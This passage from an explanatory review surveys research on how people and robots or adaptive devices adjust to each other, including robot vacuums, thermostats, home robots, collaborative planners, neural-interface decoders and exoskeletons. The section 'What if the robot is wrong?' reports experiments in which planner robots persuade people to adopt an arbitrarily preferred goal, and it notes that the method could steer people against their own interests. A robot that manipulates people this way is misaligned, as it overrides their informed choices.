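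These discrepancies are stronger evidence than the interviews alone because the device's records contradict what the owners said. They also show why such a loop can stall, since the Nest learned from adjustments and its schedule hardly changed when people made few of them. Someone who leaves the thermostat alone may be comfortable or may have stopped paying attention, and the device receives the same data either way.

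The nine households had volunteered for a second round of interviews, so they may not represent even the original 19. *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How?* (Méndez, Meier and colleagues, 2026) analysed data sent in by thermostats in 1,263 California households between 2017 and 2025. The owners had agreed to share the data, and nobody asked them to change anything or to remember what they had done.

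In 63.4% of the households, people used only the thermostat's three default schedules (Home, Sleep and Away). The target temperatures showed no drift from year to year and did not shift detectably even in 2020, when the pandemic changed how much time people spent at home. Méndez and colleagues infer that these owners set up the thermostat once and never revisited its settings.

Another 29.5% kept adding schedules over the years, so attention does not fade in every home. These owners seem to enjoy the tinkering or find it worth the effort. Owners in the sample gave their schedules names such as "yoga", "movie time" and "peak cost".

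The study supports the 2014 finding only indirectly. The thermostats were a different brand, Ecobee, and the analysis covers schedules people set up, without testing whether a device could learn one. It also leaves out manual adjustments lasting an hour or two, so a household could have changed the temperature every evening and still count as passive. And since the data describe the group's typical settings, changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out. Even so, nine years of records make it hard to argue that most owners keep fine-tuning their schedules once the novelty has gone.

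### Reminders and stories from a robot

Newer home robots can talk and interpret camera images, which gives people more to react to, but studies of them have been much shorter. Xu, Michaelis and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Robots for Families*, placed a wheeled robot with a screen in eight homes for about four days. Each family had helped write a plan for it, such as reminding a boy to brush his teeth at around 9:30 pm. The robot drove to a chosen spot, took a picture, and used an image model to check that the conditions were right before giving the reminder. It did not revise the plan from day to day.

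The robots gave 77 reminders, not counting any they worked into conversations. Their cameras triggered 49, and family members called up the other 28 on the robots' screens. One family received 25 and another only two, partly because several robots failed to dock and ran out of power.

These logs show what the robot did, but Xu and colleagues relied mainly on interviews to learn how it affected the children. Parents said their children took reminders better from a robot than from them. One boy checked the screen and went upstairs to brush his teeth without anyone asking. Another told the robot to shut up when it said it was time for bed.

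A third boy usually used his iPad in the living room, where the robot was supposed to limit his screen time. During the study he mostly used it in his bedroom upstairs, possibly to avoid the robot's reminders. If the robot had been learning from its camera, it would have recorded a drop in screen time even if he used the iPad as much as before.

Families doubted that four days was enough to judge. Five of the eight departed from their normal schedule during those days. One girl fell ill, which changed her bedtime and cut her violin practice, and another family ate on the patio for several evenings, out of the robot's reach. With so much ordinary variation, only a large change in routine would show up within four days.

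Antony, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured behaviour better in *ELLA*. ELLA is a storytelling robot for children aged four to six, and ten children had it at home for eight days. Parents chose four words for it to teach, and the researchers prepared and checked the stories in advance. After each story, the robot used a language model to discuss it with the child. The robot recorded every session, parents filled in a daily diary, and the children took a picture test of the four words before and after.

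On average, the children used the robot on 5.9 of the eight days, and the number of target words they recognised rose by 2.6. Their average reply to the robot was also about 0.9 words longer in the last four days than in the first four. The study had no comparison group, so some of these gains may reflect shy children getting used to the robot.

Parents noticed that children spoke more slowly, loudly and clearly so that the robot would understand them. Several also reported longer and more complete sentences, especially after the researchers had explained that full sentences would help, so the children were partly following instructions. But children also made some adjustments that nobody had asked for. One girl began repeating her answers when a loose cable stopped the robot from tilting its head, the usual sign that it had registered what she said.

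The rest of the family adapted as well. The robot could not tell speakers apart, so families hushed siblings, sent them to play elsewhere or moved the robot from the living room to a bedroom. Where families kept the robot also affected how often children used it. When parents kept it safely out of the way, they had to remember to bring it out, and one forgot for two days.

Children started only 16 of the sessions recorded in the diaries, while parents prompted 34 and 19 were part of a scheduled routine. One girl became bored and frustrated when she used the robot every day. Antony and colleagues had told parents that missing days was fine, but some families still came to see the daily story as an obligation. In a study this short, regular use may reflect the parents' commitment to the research more than a new family habit.

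For older people, there is only one striking case so far. Los Angeles Times' *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes* describes a University of New Hampshire pilot in the home of Brian and Brenda Marquis. Brian, 59, has dementia and a brain injury from a car crash. A wheeled robot called Stretch 4 prompts him to eat lunch, drink water and exercise, and reminds him to wash after he enters the bathroom. The researchers set these prompts in advance in a care plan.

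Brian says the robot has set him almost free, because he could not remember to wash. Brenda used to order groceries online because she was afraid to leave him alone for long, but now she goes to the shop herself. These are the couple's own accounts, and the article gives no measurements of how much Brian eats or drinks. Success would also mean something different for him than for the others. If he eats lunch only when the robot prompts him, he has not formed a new habit, but the prompts may still meet his need.

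### Which changes outlast the novelty

Most of these studies combine things that researchers could check with things that people told them:

| Device and study | Size | Time with the device | What researchers could check | What they had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roomba or stick vacuum, NSF | 6 families | 1 year | Photographs | Who cleaned and when |
| Roomba, Sung and colleagues | 30 households | 6 months | State of the rooms, first use | How often it ran, who ran it |
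| Roomba, Bauwens and Fink | 9 households | 6 months | State of the rooms | Which chores people dropped |
| Nest, Yang and Newman | 19 households | Mostly 1–9 months | Schedules and running times in 10 homes | Reasons for each adjustment |
| Nest, Yang and colleagues | 9 households | 12–21 months | Schedules and running times | How often people checked them |
| Ecobee, Méndez and colleagues | 1,263 households | Up to 9 years | Settings and running times | Nothing, but reasons are unknown |
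| Reminder robot, Xu and colleagues | 8 families | 4 days | Reminders given | Whether children complied |
| ELLA, Antony and colleagues | 10 children | 8 days | Sessions, speech, word test | Use of the words elsewhere |

The physical changes are the best established. Three studies found people clearing floors for a robot vacuum, and in Atlanta they were still doing it after six months. There is also good evidence that owners paid less attention to the Nest over time, since its records showed settings they had stopped checking. The evidence that a robot changes who does the housework is weaker, because it comes from a few families and the Swiss study did not find this change.

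The results for the reminder robot and ELLA are provisional because both studies ended well within the first month. At that stage, the Atlanta households were still running their vacuums on the porch for fun. The two studies show that people can adjust to a robot within days, but not that the adjustments last, since the boy with the iPad might have come back downstairs in the second week.

The Nest is the only device here that kept updating its model of the household's routine based on what people did. It controlled only temperature, and much of the mutual adjustment happened in the first few months. A robot that brings meals and tidies rooms would affect many more habits, but none of these studies followed one that kept learning in a real home.

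## How can a robot plan around a person who may or may not adapt?

The Nest's software couldn't predict how its owners would adjust to it. A robot could plan for such adjustments, but people differ in how willing they are to change, and the robot can't predict how willing a new partner will be. In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) treat this willingness as a hidden state that the robot estimates as they work together.

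In their main example, a person and a mobile robot called HERB carry a table out of a room. They can turn the table so that HERB faces the door or faces away from it. The researchers assume that facing the door is better, because HERB's forward-facing sensor then has a clear view of the exit. Someone new to the robot doesn't know about the sensor and may turn the table the other way. When the two push in opposite directions, the table doesn't move.

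If HERB always gives in, the team may end up with the worse option, but if it never does, the person has to give in and may stop trusting it. The aim is for the robot to insist with people who are likely to follow and give in to those who aren't.

### Modes, memory and adaptability

Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues had introduced the underlying theory, the bounded-memory adaptation model, a year earlier in *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*. In this model, a mode is a complete way of doing the task that specifies what both partners do at each step. The table task has two modes, one for each direction of turning. If the person sees the robot following a different mode from their own, they switch to the robot's mode with probability *α*, their adaptability, and otherwise keep their own. Adaptability ranges from 0, for someone who never switches, to 1, for someone who switches at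 the first opportunity.

The model also assumes that the person judges which mode the robot is following by looking only at the last *k* steps and picking the most common mode. This limit reflects the economist Herbert Simon's argument that people often lack the time and mental capacity for perfectly rational decisions. It also keeps the calculation manageable, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with *k*. With *k* = 3, the table task has 734 combinations of table position and recent modes. The researchers allowed five values of *α*, which makes 3,670 states.

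The robot's planner works like the agent in the tiger example, and the only thing it can't observe is *α*, the person's willingness to adapt. Instead of listening, the robot pushes against the person. This uses a step and shows how willing they are to adapt, but it may also change their mind.

### When should the robot give in?

This example uses invented numbers and simplifies the planner to one decision at a time. The robot starts by treating five values of *α* as equally likely. The person pushes towards their preferred position. The robot learns nothing about *α* from this, because the person has not yet seen what the robot will do. The robot pushes back, and the person either refuses to change or switches.

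By Bayes' rule, a refusal multiplies the probability of each value by 1 − *α*, and a switch multiplies it by *α*. The robot then rescales the results to add up to 100%:

| | *α* = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.50 |
| After one refusal | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0.25 |
| After one switch | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 0.75 |

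Suppose the robot's preferred position is worth 10 and the person's is worth 8, and each lost step reduces the final reward by 10%. If the robot goes along with the person immediately, the team earns 8. If the robot pushes back once, the team loses a step and earns 10 × 0.9 = 9 if the person switches, or 8 × 0.9 = 7.2 if the person refuses and the robot gives in.

The probability of a switch is *m*, the mean of the robot's belief. Pushing back is worthwhile if 9*m* + 7.2(1 − *m*) is greater than 8, so *m* must be above about 0.44. At the start, *m* is 0.5, so the robot pushes back, for an expected reward of 8.1. After one refusal, *m* falls to 0.25. Giving in now earns 7.2, because one step is already lost. Pushing back again would use up a second step and earn only about 6.9 on average, so the robot gives in.

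The robot's persistence depends heavily on the values its designers choose. If the person's position were worth only 5, the threshold would fall to about 0.11, and the robot would give in only after four refusals. If the position were worth 9 or more, the robot would never push back, because the delay would lose at least as much value as pushing back could gain.

In the full model, both partners choose their moves at the same time, turning the table takes several steps, and the planner looks further ahead. The robot still behaves similarly. In simulations, it gave in to a partner with *α* = 0 after two steps, and it guided partners with *α* = 0.75 and *α* = 1 to its own goal.

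### A test against two other robots

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the planner with 69 people recruited online, who clicked buttons to turn the table and watched videos of the result. Participants first chose which way they wanted the table to face. To encourage them to choose the worse position, the researchers told them the table was already turned slightly towards it. The researchers excluded anyone who still preferred the robot's position, so everyone began by disagreeing with the robot.

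One group worked with the planner, and another with a robot that never gave in, so the participants could finish only by following it. The third group used cross-training, which Nikolaidis and Julie Shah had developed at MIT to teach robots people's preferences. The method imitates human teams whose members swap jobs to learn what to expect from each other. It has two phases:

1. In the forward phase, the person and the robot do their own jobs, and the robot observes how the person acts.
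2. In the rotation phase, they swap roles. The person shows the robot how they would like it to do its job, and the robot updates its estimate of their preferences.

The robot then works out a new policy. In an earlier study, human-robot teams trained in a virtual environment and then did the real task. According to MIT News, the person and the robot worked at the same time for 71% longer after cross-training than after conventional reward-based training.

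In the table experiment, 57% of participants who worked with the planner adopted the robot's strategy, compared with 26% after cross-training (p = 0.036). Participants also rated the planner's robot as more trustworthy than the one that never gave in (p = 0.048), although they were not significantly more satisfied with their teamwork. Their trust was about as high as after cross-training.

The comparison favours the planner, because cross-training is meant to learn what people want and help them do it, not to change their minds. A low rate of switching is therefore partly a sign that cross-training worked. The experiment shows that the planner can get more people to adopt the robot's strategy while keeping their trust. Because no participants carried a table, it doesn't show that they would carry one better.

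An earlier pilot with 30 people shows why the model needs more than one step of memory. With *k* = 1, the partners kept switching back and forth in 23% of runs, like two pedestrians who both step aside in the same direction. If the person and the robot give in at the same moment, they still disagree, but each now pushes for the other's original position. The person then goes back to their first choice, which is also what the robot did on the previous step. A robot that assumes a one-step memory treats this as the person following its lead, predicts that they will follow again, and returns to its own goal. With *k* = 3, it takes the earlier steps into account and infers that the person is insisting.

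### People learn that the robot gives in

Nikolaidis and colleagues expected people to trust the robot more after it gave in to them, and so be more willing to follow it next time. In a further online experiment, 43 people did the table task twice. The robot then reset its belief about their adaptability, and they did the task twice more.

Trust in the robot rose among participants who had kept their own strategy in the first half, but their willingness to follow it hardly changed. Only 13% of them changed their strategy in the second half. Among all participants, 47% adopted the robot's strategy in the first half and 53% in the second, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the participants who kept their own strategy saw no reason to change after finishing the task their own way. These participants had also become more confident in their own ability.

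Another experiment tested whether this carried over to a different task. After the table task, 58 people did an on-screen task in which they met the robot head-on in a hallway and either they or the robot had to change sides. Of those who had insisted in the table task, 79% insisted again. One explained that the robot would eventually work it out, "so I stood my ground". Those who had followed the robot in the table task split evenly between insisting and changing sides.

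These results are awkward for a model that treats adaptability as fixed during a task and doesn't describe how it changes between tasks. People may insist partly because they have learned that the robot will give in. If so, giving in during one task makes a person harder to guide in the next. But the experiment can't rule out the simpler explanation that some people are stubborn in both tasks, because it had no comparison group who insisted at first and then found that the robot would not give in.

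*Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) presents a more recent model, in which a person's willingness to adapt can change. The hidden state is whether the person is currently leading or following, and the robot predicts how its own movements might change that role. These predictions rely on an assumption about how people change roles, which may be wrong for a particular person.

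### Failing on purpose

In the bounded-memory model, people adapt by switching to the robot's strategy, but people can also adapt to what the robot can and can't do. If a robot keeps knocking a box over, for example, its partner may move the box. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a game in which a person gradually learns about a robot's limitations.

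In their experiment, a person and a real robot cleared a table together in three rounds. They earned a point for each object that ended up in a bin. The robot did not know where one of the bins was, so it could knock another bin full of cups off the table while reaching for the nearer of two bottles. The farther bottle was too heavy for it to lift until someone emptied out the water. The person did not know about either problem. Their joint score depended on what each of them did:

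| Robot's action | Person clears the cups | Person also moves a bin | Person also moves a bin and empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays idle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Picks up the nearer bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Tries to pick up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

In the model, the robot knows the whole table from the start, while the person initially just clears the cups. After each round, the person has a 90% chance of learning the row for the action the robot just took. This probability is also called *α*, but here it measures learning about the robot rather than willingness to copy it.

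In this model, the robot's best plan is to try for both bottles right away, even though the first attempt will fail. The team earns nothing in the first round, 3.6 on average in the second and almost 4 in the third, for a total of about 7.6. Picking up only the nearer bottle in every round would earn about 6.8, and staying idle would earn 6.

The researchers compared this plan with one based on the assumption that people learn the whole table after seeing any action. Under that assumption, the robot picked up the nearer bottle first and went for both in the second round. By then, people had seen the problem with the bin, but most still didn't know to empty the bottle.

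With 60 participants from a university campus, the robot that failed early earned 42% more over the three rounds. It earned 52% more in a version where the experimenter asked people what they had learned and passed their answers to the robot. In the second round, 73% of those working with the early-failing robot gave the best response, fewer than the 90% assumed in the model, but everyone had learned by the third round.

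The experimenter told participants that the robot's motors had exceeded their torque limits and explained how torque depends on distance and force, so they did not have to work everything out from the failure. A robot that could ask people to empty the bottle might not need to waste a round showing them why. The advantage of failing early also shrinks in longer tasks, where people eventually learn the robot's limits anyway. In some homes, though, a brief, safe failure with minor consequences could be a good way to correct someone's expectations of a robot.

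### Practising with partners who adapt

Both of these models rely on rules that researchers wrote in advance to describe human behaviour. A robot could instead learn by practising with simulated partners, but most such partners don't adapt to what the robot does. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to train an agent with partners that do adapt. The researchers tested it in an on-screen cooking game with no physical robot.

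In each game, two cooks have to make one of three salads without talking to each other. Each can reach only some of the ingredients, so they have to choose the same recipe. Two agents trained together to prepare for an adaptive partner may develop a private convention that a new partner wouldn't understand. For example, one agent might step left before picking up a tomato, and the other might learn to treat this as a signal for tomato salad.

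Biswas and colleagues found that agents trained together succeeded in every game with their original partners, but in only 18.75% of games with partners from other training runs. Some of these new pairs failed even though both agents had learned to make the same recipe.

NestRL avoids this by training in stages:

1. Researchers write simple partners, each of which follows a fixed strategy and doesn't adapt.
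2. They train a group of agents with these partners. The agents don't know in advance which recipe a partner will choose, so they learn to adapt to it.
3. They freeze these adaptive agents, so that they can still respond during a game but no longer learn new strategies. They then train the final agent with them.

The partners never learn while the agent is being trained, so they can't invent a private signal with it. Biswas and colleagues prove that this prevents private conventions if the original partners have none and each new agent learns a perfect response to all of its partners. Real training only approximates the second condition.

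The adaptive agents learned to wait and see what their partner would make. The final agent learned to take the lead because it had practised with partners that waited. It chose a recipe first in about 80% of games, and its partner followed in 84% of those games. Rival agents chose first in only 23% to 46% of games, which often led to deadlock.

The NestRL agent succeeded in 82% of games with adaptive partners it had not met before. Five rival systems, trained as usual with fixed partners, succeeded in 35% to 56%. When the researchers also used nested training for these systems, they succeeded in 68% to 92% of games, and three did better than the NestRL agent. The training method therefore seems to matter more than the design of the agent. But the researchers had created the unfamiliar partners in the same way as the training partners, so this was a fairly easy test.

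In a better test, with human partners, 25 people played with both the NestRL agent and a rival called PACE. They completed 79.6% of deliveries with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE. Their success rate tended to rise over the five games in a round with NestRL but stayed flat with PACE.

This is good evidence that practicing with adaptive partners can help an agent work with people, at least in a simple game. However, the two cooks share a goal, so it doesn't matter who chooses the recipe as long as they agree. Biswas and colleagues leave cases where people have private information or different goals to future work.

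### What if the robot is wrong?

For the table task, researchers decided which position was better and set the planner's rewards to match. They did not measure whether facing the door helped HERB. If HERB faces the door, the person at the other end of the table may have to walk out backwards, but the rewards don't include this drawback.

When a person refuses to adapt, the robot also can't learn that its own goal is worse. The person might refuse out of habit, or because they know there is a step outside the door. In both cases, the robot concludes that the person is less adaptable and doesn't change how it values the two positions. It may give in this time, but it will still prefer the same position next time.

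In his doctoral thesis, *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis (2017) describes an experiment in which the robot's goal had no real advantage. Fifty-one people used a joystick to guide a robotic arm to one of two bottles. After each person chose a bottle, the researchers programmed the robot to treat the other one as better. They told people in the group working with the planner that the robot had "a mind of its own", but did not explain why it might prefer the other bottle.

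Nine of the 16 people in this group guided the arm to the robot's bottle in the final trial. In another group, where the robot helped people reach the bottle they wanted, only two of 17 changed their choice. People also trusted the robot that used the planner more than one that never yielded to the person's choice. People's willingness to follow a robot is therefore weak evidence that the robot's choice is better. The same method could also be used to steer people against their own interests.

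Small changes in the robot's settings also changed its behavior a lot. In the arm experiment, the preferred bottle was worth 11 points and the other 10, with a penalty of 0.32 for following a different mode from the person's. In simulations, the robot ignored people's wishes altogether when the penalty was smaller, and almost always followed them when it was 0.45 or more.

One way to make the robot's preference less arbitrary would be to explain it. In another online version of the table task, Nikolaidis studied 151 people and compared a silent planner with two that could speak. The results were:

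- With the silent robot, 60% of people adopted its strategy.
- When the robot could say "I think I know the best way of doing the task", 79% did so, but this was not a statistically significant improvement.
- When it could tell people which way to turn the table, everyone did so.

Several people did not believe the robot knew best. Removing "I think" from its statement raised the proportion to 90%, again not a significant improvement, and some people still thought the robot was wrong. The robot never gave its actual reason, which was that it needed to see the door. Nikolaidis suggests trying a more informative explanation, which would also let people point out anything the robot had missed.

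Other planners give more weight to what the person wants. In *I've Changed My Mind* (2025), the robot tries to help with the person's own goal and allows for that goal to change during the task. For example, a robot guiding a pedestrian to a destination it doesn't know can choose a route past junctions where the pedestrian's turns will reveal where they want to go. The robot still influences the person's route, but it does so to find out how to help.

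The robot in *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* (2025) has its own task but adapts to the person as far as that task allows. A setting controls how often the robot gives the person feedback, but the robot always warns them about available actions that would make its task impossible. If its task were only to get the table through the door, such a robot could accept either direction and warn the person when they were about to get the table stuck.

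## How do people and robots learn together through practice?

The planners above start with a model of how people adapt. A person and a robot can also learn to work together without such a model, by repeating a job and keeping what works, though it is then hard to tell which of them learned.

### Digging out an earthquake victim

van Zoelen and colleagues studied this with an on-screen rescue task. A person and a virtual robot had to free a victim from a pile of rocks and clear a path to one side, quickly and without letting more rocks fall on the victim. The robot could lift rocks of any size and break the large ones. The person could lift only small rocks, but could foresee which ones would fall.

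The robot chose between three built-in strategies: picking up everything, staying passive except with large rocks, and breaking rocks. It kept a score for each strategy in each phase of the task. All scores started at zero, and the robot lowered them according to the time lost and the harm done to the victim. An untried strategy therefore always scored higher than a tried one, so the robot tried all three in the first three runs. From the fourth run on, it used the strategy with the highest score.

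Twenty-four people took part from home, playing one layout five times and a harder one three times. They rated the teamwork highly after the first run but lower after the second and third, when the robot switched to strategies that were harder to follow. The ratings then recovered, fell when the layout changed, and rose again by the last run.

The researchers identified 23 interaction patterns in the recordings. Five are stable ways of working, such as taking turns to act and wait, or "damage control", in which the person keeps the robot's mistakes from hurting the victim. The other 18 are sudden adaptations that can move the pair from one stable pattern to another. For example, a person copies the robot, discovers something it can do, or tries to show it what to do by acting it out. Some, such as feeling left alone by the robot, are reactions rather than changes in behaviour.

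The researchers also sorted 21 of the participants by how they adapted over the whole session. Eight showed no sign of adapting, six learned to alternate between acting and waiting, and seven discovered that they could direct the robot by waiting on top of a rock until the robot lifted or broke it. The robots paired with these last seven began to favour the passive and breaking strategies during the first layout, earlier than the other robots did.

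van Zoelen and colleagues take this as a sign that the people's learning helped the robots learn. They did not test the difference statistically, however, and the influence could also run the other way. A person whose robot happened to break more rocks had more chances to notice what set it off.

This kind of adjustment is often unconscious, which is why their theory of co-learning adds a stage in which the partners talk about it. The experiment left that stage out, so a person who had found the waiting trick could not tell the robot about it.

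### Pulling a robot to its feet

Researchers can find out who is learning by switching off the robot's learning and seeing what the person's learning achieves alone. Ikemoto, Ben Amor and colleagues did this in *Physical Human–Robot Interaction* (2012) with CB2, a 33-kilogram, child-sized robot with soft, air-driven joints. Five people took CB2 by the hands and helped it stand up, which it could not do without them.

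CB2 stood up by moving through three postures and had to learn when to switch from one to the next. The right moment depends on the helper's build and skill. The helper told the robot whether each attempt had gone well. The robot stored examples, replacing failures with successes, and after every ten attempts it used them to work out which body positions should trigger a switch.

The researchers measured how much the robot's joint angles jumped from one moment to the next, since a jerky rise meant the person and the robot were working against each other. Each person helped CB2 up 30 times while it learned, then did a round in which it switched postures at fixed times. In a final round, the robot started learning again from nothing.

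The movement became significantly smoother for only one of the five people when the robot's learning was switched off and its timing was fixed, compared with three in the first learning round and all five in the last. To check that people weren't just getting used to CB2, the researchers had everyone repeat the fixed-timing round three times in a row. Only one person improved in the first of these rounds, and only one in the third.

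So the robot's learning accounted for most of the improvement. But the people's experience probably mattered too, because nothing else carried over from the first learning round to the last. CB2 intimidated the participants at first, and they grew more comfortable with it. With five people, the difference between three and five could also be due to chance. The researchers measured the robot's joints rather than how hard the helpers pulled.

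A more recent experiment shows how much is lost without such a comparison. van Hall, Haninger and Peternel (2026), in *Human Sensorimotor Model Adaptation*, had a person and a robot arm move the arm's tip together to a point just above a work surface. The robot controlled the height, so that the tip could not hit the surface, and the person steered it sideways. The robot predicted how long each movement would take with Fitts' law, a standard formula for aimed movements:

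T = *a* + *b* log₂(D/W + 1)

Here D is the distance to the target and W is the target's width, so targets that are farther away or smaller take longer to reach. After each reach, the robot re-estimated *a* and *b* from how long the movement took and used the new values to plan the next reach.

After 15 reaches with the arm's help, the robot predicted that a typical movement would take 0.70 seconds, compared with 1.30 seconds after 15 reaches without help. Only one person took part, so the result shows only that the method is feasible. The study also didn't test an arm that helped with fixed timing, so it can't separate the effect of adjusting the timing from the overall benefit of the arm's help.

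This robot also has a small feedback loop. It drives the arm at its planned pace, and the person has to push against the stiff arm to finish earlier or later. The time it measures therefore partly reflects the pace it planned, much as the lunch robot's log partly reflects when that robot brought the plate.

### Talking about what a command means

CB2's helpers could only tell it whether an attempt had gone well. *SIL* (Symbiotic Interactive Learning) lets a mobile robot and its user resolve misunderstandings through conversation.

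The software represents the task as a list of 256 numbers, and its estimate of what the user has in mind as a second list. After each exchange, it updates each list by mixing in the latest exchange and pulling the list slightly towards the other one. The pull on the user's list is up to twice as strong after a failure as after a success, on the assumption that people rephrase commands that fail.

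The software then calculates an alignment score:

ρ = (1 + similarity)/2 × the user's confidence × the robot's confidence

Similarity is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite ones. If ρ falls below 0.6, the robot stops and asks the user to clarify. For example, if the user says "go there and return here", it suggests likely destinations based on earlier conversations. The user's choice updates both lists, and the robot stores the exchange for next time. The initial confidence values are 0.8 and 0.5, so even identical lists give a ρ of only 0.4, and a robot that has just met someone should therefore start by asking questions.

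The researchers ran 350 episodes in simulation and on two real robots. In some, they taught the robot a private phrase, such as "patrol now" for driving between the corridor and the kitchen, then gave it other jobs before using the phrase again. The full SIL system completed 90.4% of tasks and asked about one question for every two tasks it completed. The same language model without memory or adaptation completed 60.1%, and a version of SIL without the mutual pull between the lists completed 61.7%.

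These figures don't show that mutual adaptation alone accounts for 30 percentage points. Removing any one of the five components the researchers tested, such as the memory of past conversations, lowered performance by at least 22 points, so the parts evidently depend on one another. The plain language model also had no memory, so it was bound to fail at questions like "what did you do last?"

More importantly, the study measured only the robot's side of the adaptation. The "user's belief" is the software's own estimate, so a high alignment score means that two lists inside the robot agree, though the user may still have something else in mind. To measure the user's side, the researchers would have to ask users what they expected the robot to do and check whether those expectations became more accurate with practice.

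### How fast should the machine learn?

How fast the machine learns matters most when a person is learning a physical skill. The best evidence comes from interfaces that people control with muscle or brain signals. A program called a decoder translates these signals into movements of a cursor or an artificial hand. The signals vary between people and from day to day, so many decoders keep adjusting during use.

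*Federated Learning in Offline and Online EMG Decoding* (2025) describes one such task, in which people wear electrodes on the forearm and steer a cursor after a moving target. The target starts at a random point on its path in each trial so that nobody can memorise the route. While the user learns how different muscle contractions move the cursor, the decoder recalculates how to translate those contractions into cursor movement.

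If the user and the decoder both correct the same error at once, they can overshoot, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the user steers with one muscle, and the cursor's speed is the strength of the contraction multiplied by a gain that the decoder sets. The target moves at a speed of 10. With a gain of 2 and a contraction of 4, the cursor moves at 8, which is too slow. The decoder raises the gain to 2.5 while the user increases the contraction to 5. Either change alone would bring the cursor to 10, but together they bring it to 12.5. Both then correct for this, which returns the gain to 2 and the contraction to 4, and the cursor is too slow again.

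The cursor's speed alternates between 8 and 12.5 as long as the person and the decoder both correct the whole error at once. If the decoder makes only a fifth of its correction each time, the speed goes from 8 to 10.5 to 9.9, then stays very close to 10.

A decoder can also learn too slowly. If the gain starts at 0.5, the user has to contract at 20 to keep up with the target until the decoder adapts. The user then has to unlearn the habit of straining.

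Experiments confirm that the decoder's learning speed matters. In *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, Madduri (2024) varied the decoder's starting point, its learning rate and a penalty that discouraged large decoder settings. Only the learning rate affected how closely people tracked the target. The penalty changed how much effort they put in, as Madduri had predicted with game theory.

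The review *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* (2023) reports that, in interfaces that read brain signals, retraining the whole decoder every day disrupts the user's learning. With occasional updates, users develop much the same signs of skill as they do with a decoder that never changes. The review also cites models in which the combined system of user and decoder becomes unstable when their learning rates are poorly matched.

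Theoretical results differ on whether the decoder should adapt at all. *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Merel, Pianto and colleagues, 2015) proves that, under its assumptions, co-adaptation can't do better than the best possible fixed decoder with a user who learns to use it perfectly. *Co-adaptive learning over a countable space* (2016) shows that, under different assumptions, co-adaptive learning can outperform learning with a fixed decoder. In practice, nobody knows the best fixed decoder for a new user in advance. Adapting is a way to look for it, which is a good reason for a decoder to change a lot at first and less later.

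Users may also learn faster if they can see how the decoder interprets their signals. In *Neural Control and Learning of Simulated Hand Movements* (2026), a simulated user learned to move a hand through a decoder. Its performance peaked at 94.6% when it started from scratch, and at 97.8% when it could observe the decoder's output. With that output, it also needed about a quarter fewer practice steps to approach its peak. Real users might find the extra information distracting, so this needs testing with people.

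Even with good recordings, it is difficult to tell how much the user has learned. Waggoner (2026) makes this criticism of the 2026 journal version of Madduri's experiment in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*. Madduri's team estimated how each user responded by fitting a straight-line relationship between what happened on the screen and the user's muscle signals. But the decoder affects what happens on the screen, so the fit can change even if the user still responds in the same way.

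For instance, suppose someone always contracts with a strength equal to the square root of the cursor's distance from the target. With a poor decoder, the cursor is often 9 units away, so the person contracts at 3, and the ratio of contraction to distance is 1/3. With a better decoder, the distance is usually 1, so the contraction is also 1 and the ratio rises to 1. The straight-line fit would make the person seem to respond three times as strongly, although their rule hasn't changed.

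Waggoner also proves that the user can change while the estimate stays the same. The experiment does show that changing the decoder changes what the pair does together. To isolate the user's part, Waggoner suggests making small random changes to the decoder and observing how the user responds.

### Tuning an exoskeleton while its wearer learns to walk in it

Exoskeletons, motorised frames worn on the body, let researchers separate the two kinds of learning more clearly. In *How adaptation, training, and customization contribute to benefits from exoskeleton assistance*, Poggensee and Collins (2021) used one that helps the ankle push off at each step. Four settings control how strong the force is at its peak, when the peak comes, how quickly the force rises, and how quickly it falls.

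The right settings vary from person to person, so the software looks for them while the person walks on a treadmill:

1. The wearer walks for two minutes with one combination of settings. A mask measures the oxygen they use and the carbon dioxide they breathe out, which gives an estimate of the energy they are spending.
2. The wearer does the same with other combinations, nine in all, which takes 18 minutes.
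3. The software ranks the combinations by energy use and moves its best guess towards those that cost the least.
4. It picks new combinations around that guess and starts another round, trying a narrower range as it becomes more certain.

Wearers also use less energy as they get better at walking in the device, so a drop in energy use over a week could come from better settings or from the wearer's improvement. Poggensee and Collins therefore kept retesting one fixed, generic combination of settings, because any improvement with it had to come from the wearer.

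Fifteen healthy young adults who had never worn an exoskeleton trained in three groups of five. One group's tuning continued from day to day. A second group walked only with the generic settings, and a third group's tuning started afresh each morning. On the first day, before any training, the generic settings reduced energy use by an average of 10% compared with wearing the same exoskeleton switched off. By the end, the results were:

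| Training | Energy saved, generic settings | Energy saved, tuned settings | Practice needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning continued each day | 31% | 39% | 131 minutes |
| Generic settings only | 28% | Not tested | 218 minutes |
| Tuning restarted each day | 18% | 12% | Levelled off early, at a lower level of skill |

For the group with continued tuning, about 10 points of the 39% saving therefore came from putting the device on, 20 from practice and 9 from tuning. The group with only generic settings reached 28% without tuning, which supports this breakdown. The exact shares are uncertain with five people per group. The saving over ordinary shoes would also be smaller, because the baseline was a switched-off exoskeleton, which adds weight to the legs.

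Across all groups, people needed about 109 minutes of assisted walking to come within 5% of their eventual energy use, which is longer than most earlier exoskeleton studies lasted. But the time varies with the device. In *Metabolic cost adaptations during training with a soft exosuit* (2019), which tested a soft suit that assists the hip, two 20-minute sessions seemed to be enough.

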